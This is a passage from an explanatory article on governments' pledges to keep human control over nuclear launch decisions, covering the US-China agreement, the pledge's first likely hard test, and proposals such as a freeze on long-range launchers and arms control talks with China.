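The record so far is better than the weak wording of the pledges would suggest, because governments can evidently agree on human control when they agree on little else. China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks after November 2023, yet a year later Xi agreed with Biden on human control. The Trump administration let New START expire but repeated the American pledge three months later.

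One reason is that the promise has required them to give up almost nothing. No nuclear power is known to want a fully automatic launch system, and American commanders rejected the idea before Congress addressed it. The pledge will face its first hard test if a country begins to doubt that it could still retaliate after a first strike. A leader who expects to lose nearly all the country's missiles in half an hour may see the promise as a danger.

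Wider arms control could reduce that pressure. Kimball wants to freeze the long-range launchers of the five NPT nuclear powers at present numbers. By his count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Governments could check most of this by satellite, without inspectors. A freeze would only partly reduce the pressure, because it would not limit the number of warheads on each missile or the accuracy of the weapons. Kimball also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove the main reason for wanting a faster decision.

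A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy network, calls human control a "modest but significant entry point" for broader arms control talks with China. China has objected to transparency mainly because it would have to reveal how many warheads it has and where they are. Talks on human control would not require that, but China would have to discuss how its early-warning counterstrike would work and who would decide on a launch if Xi could not be reached.
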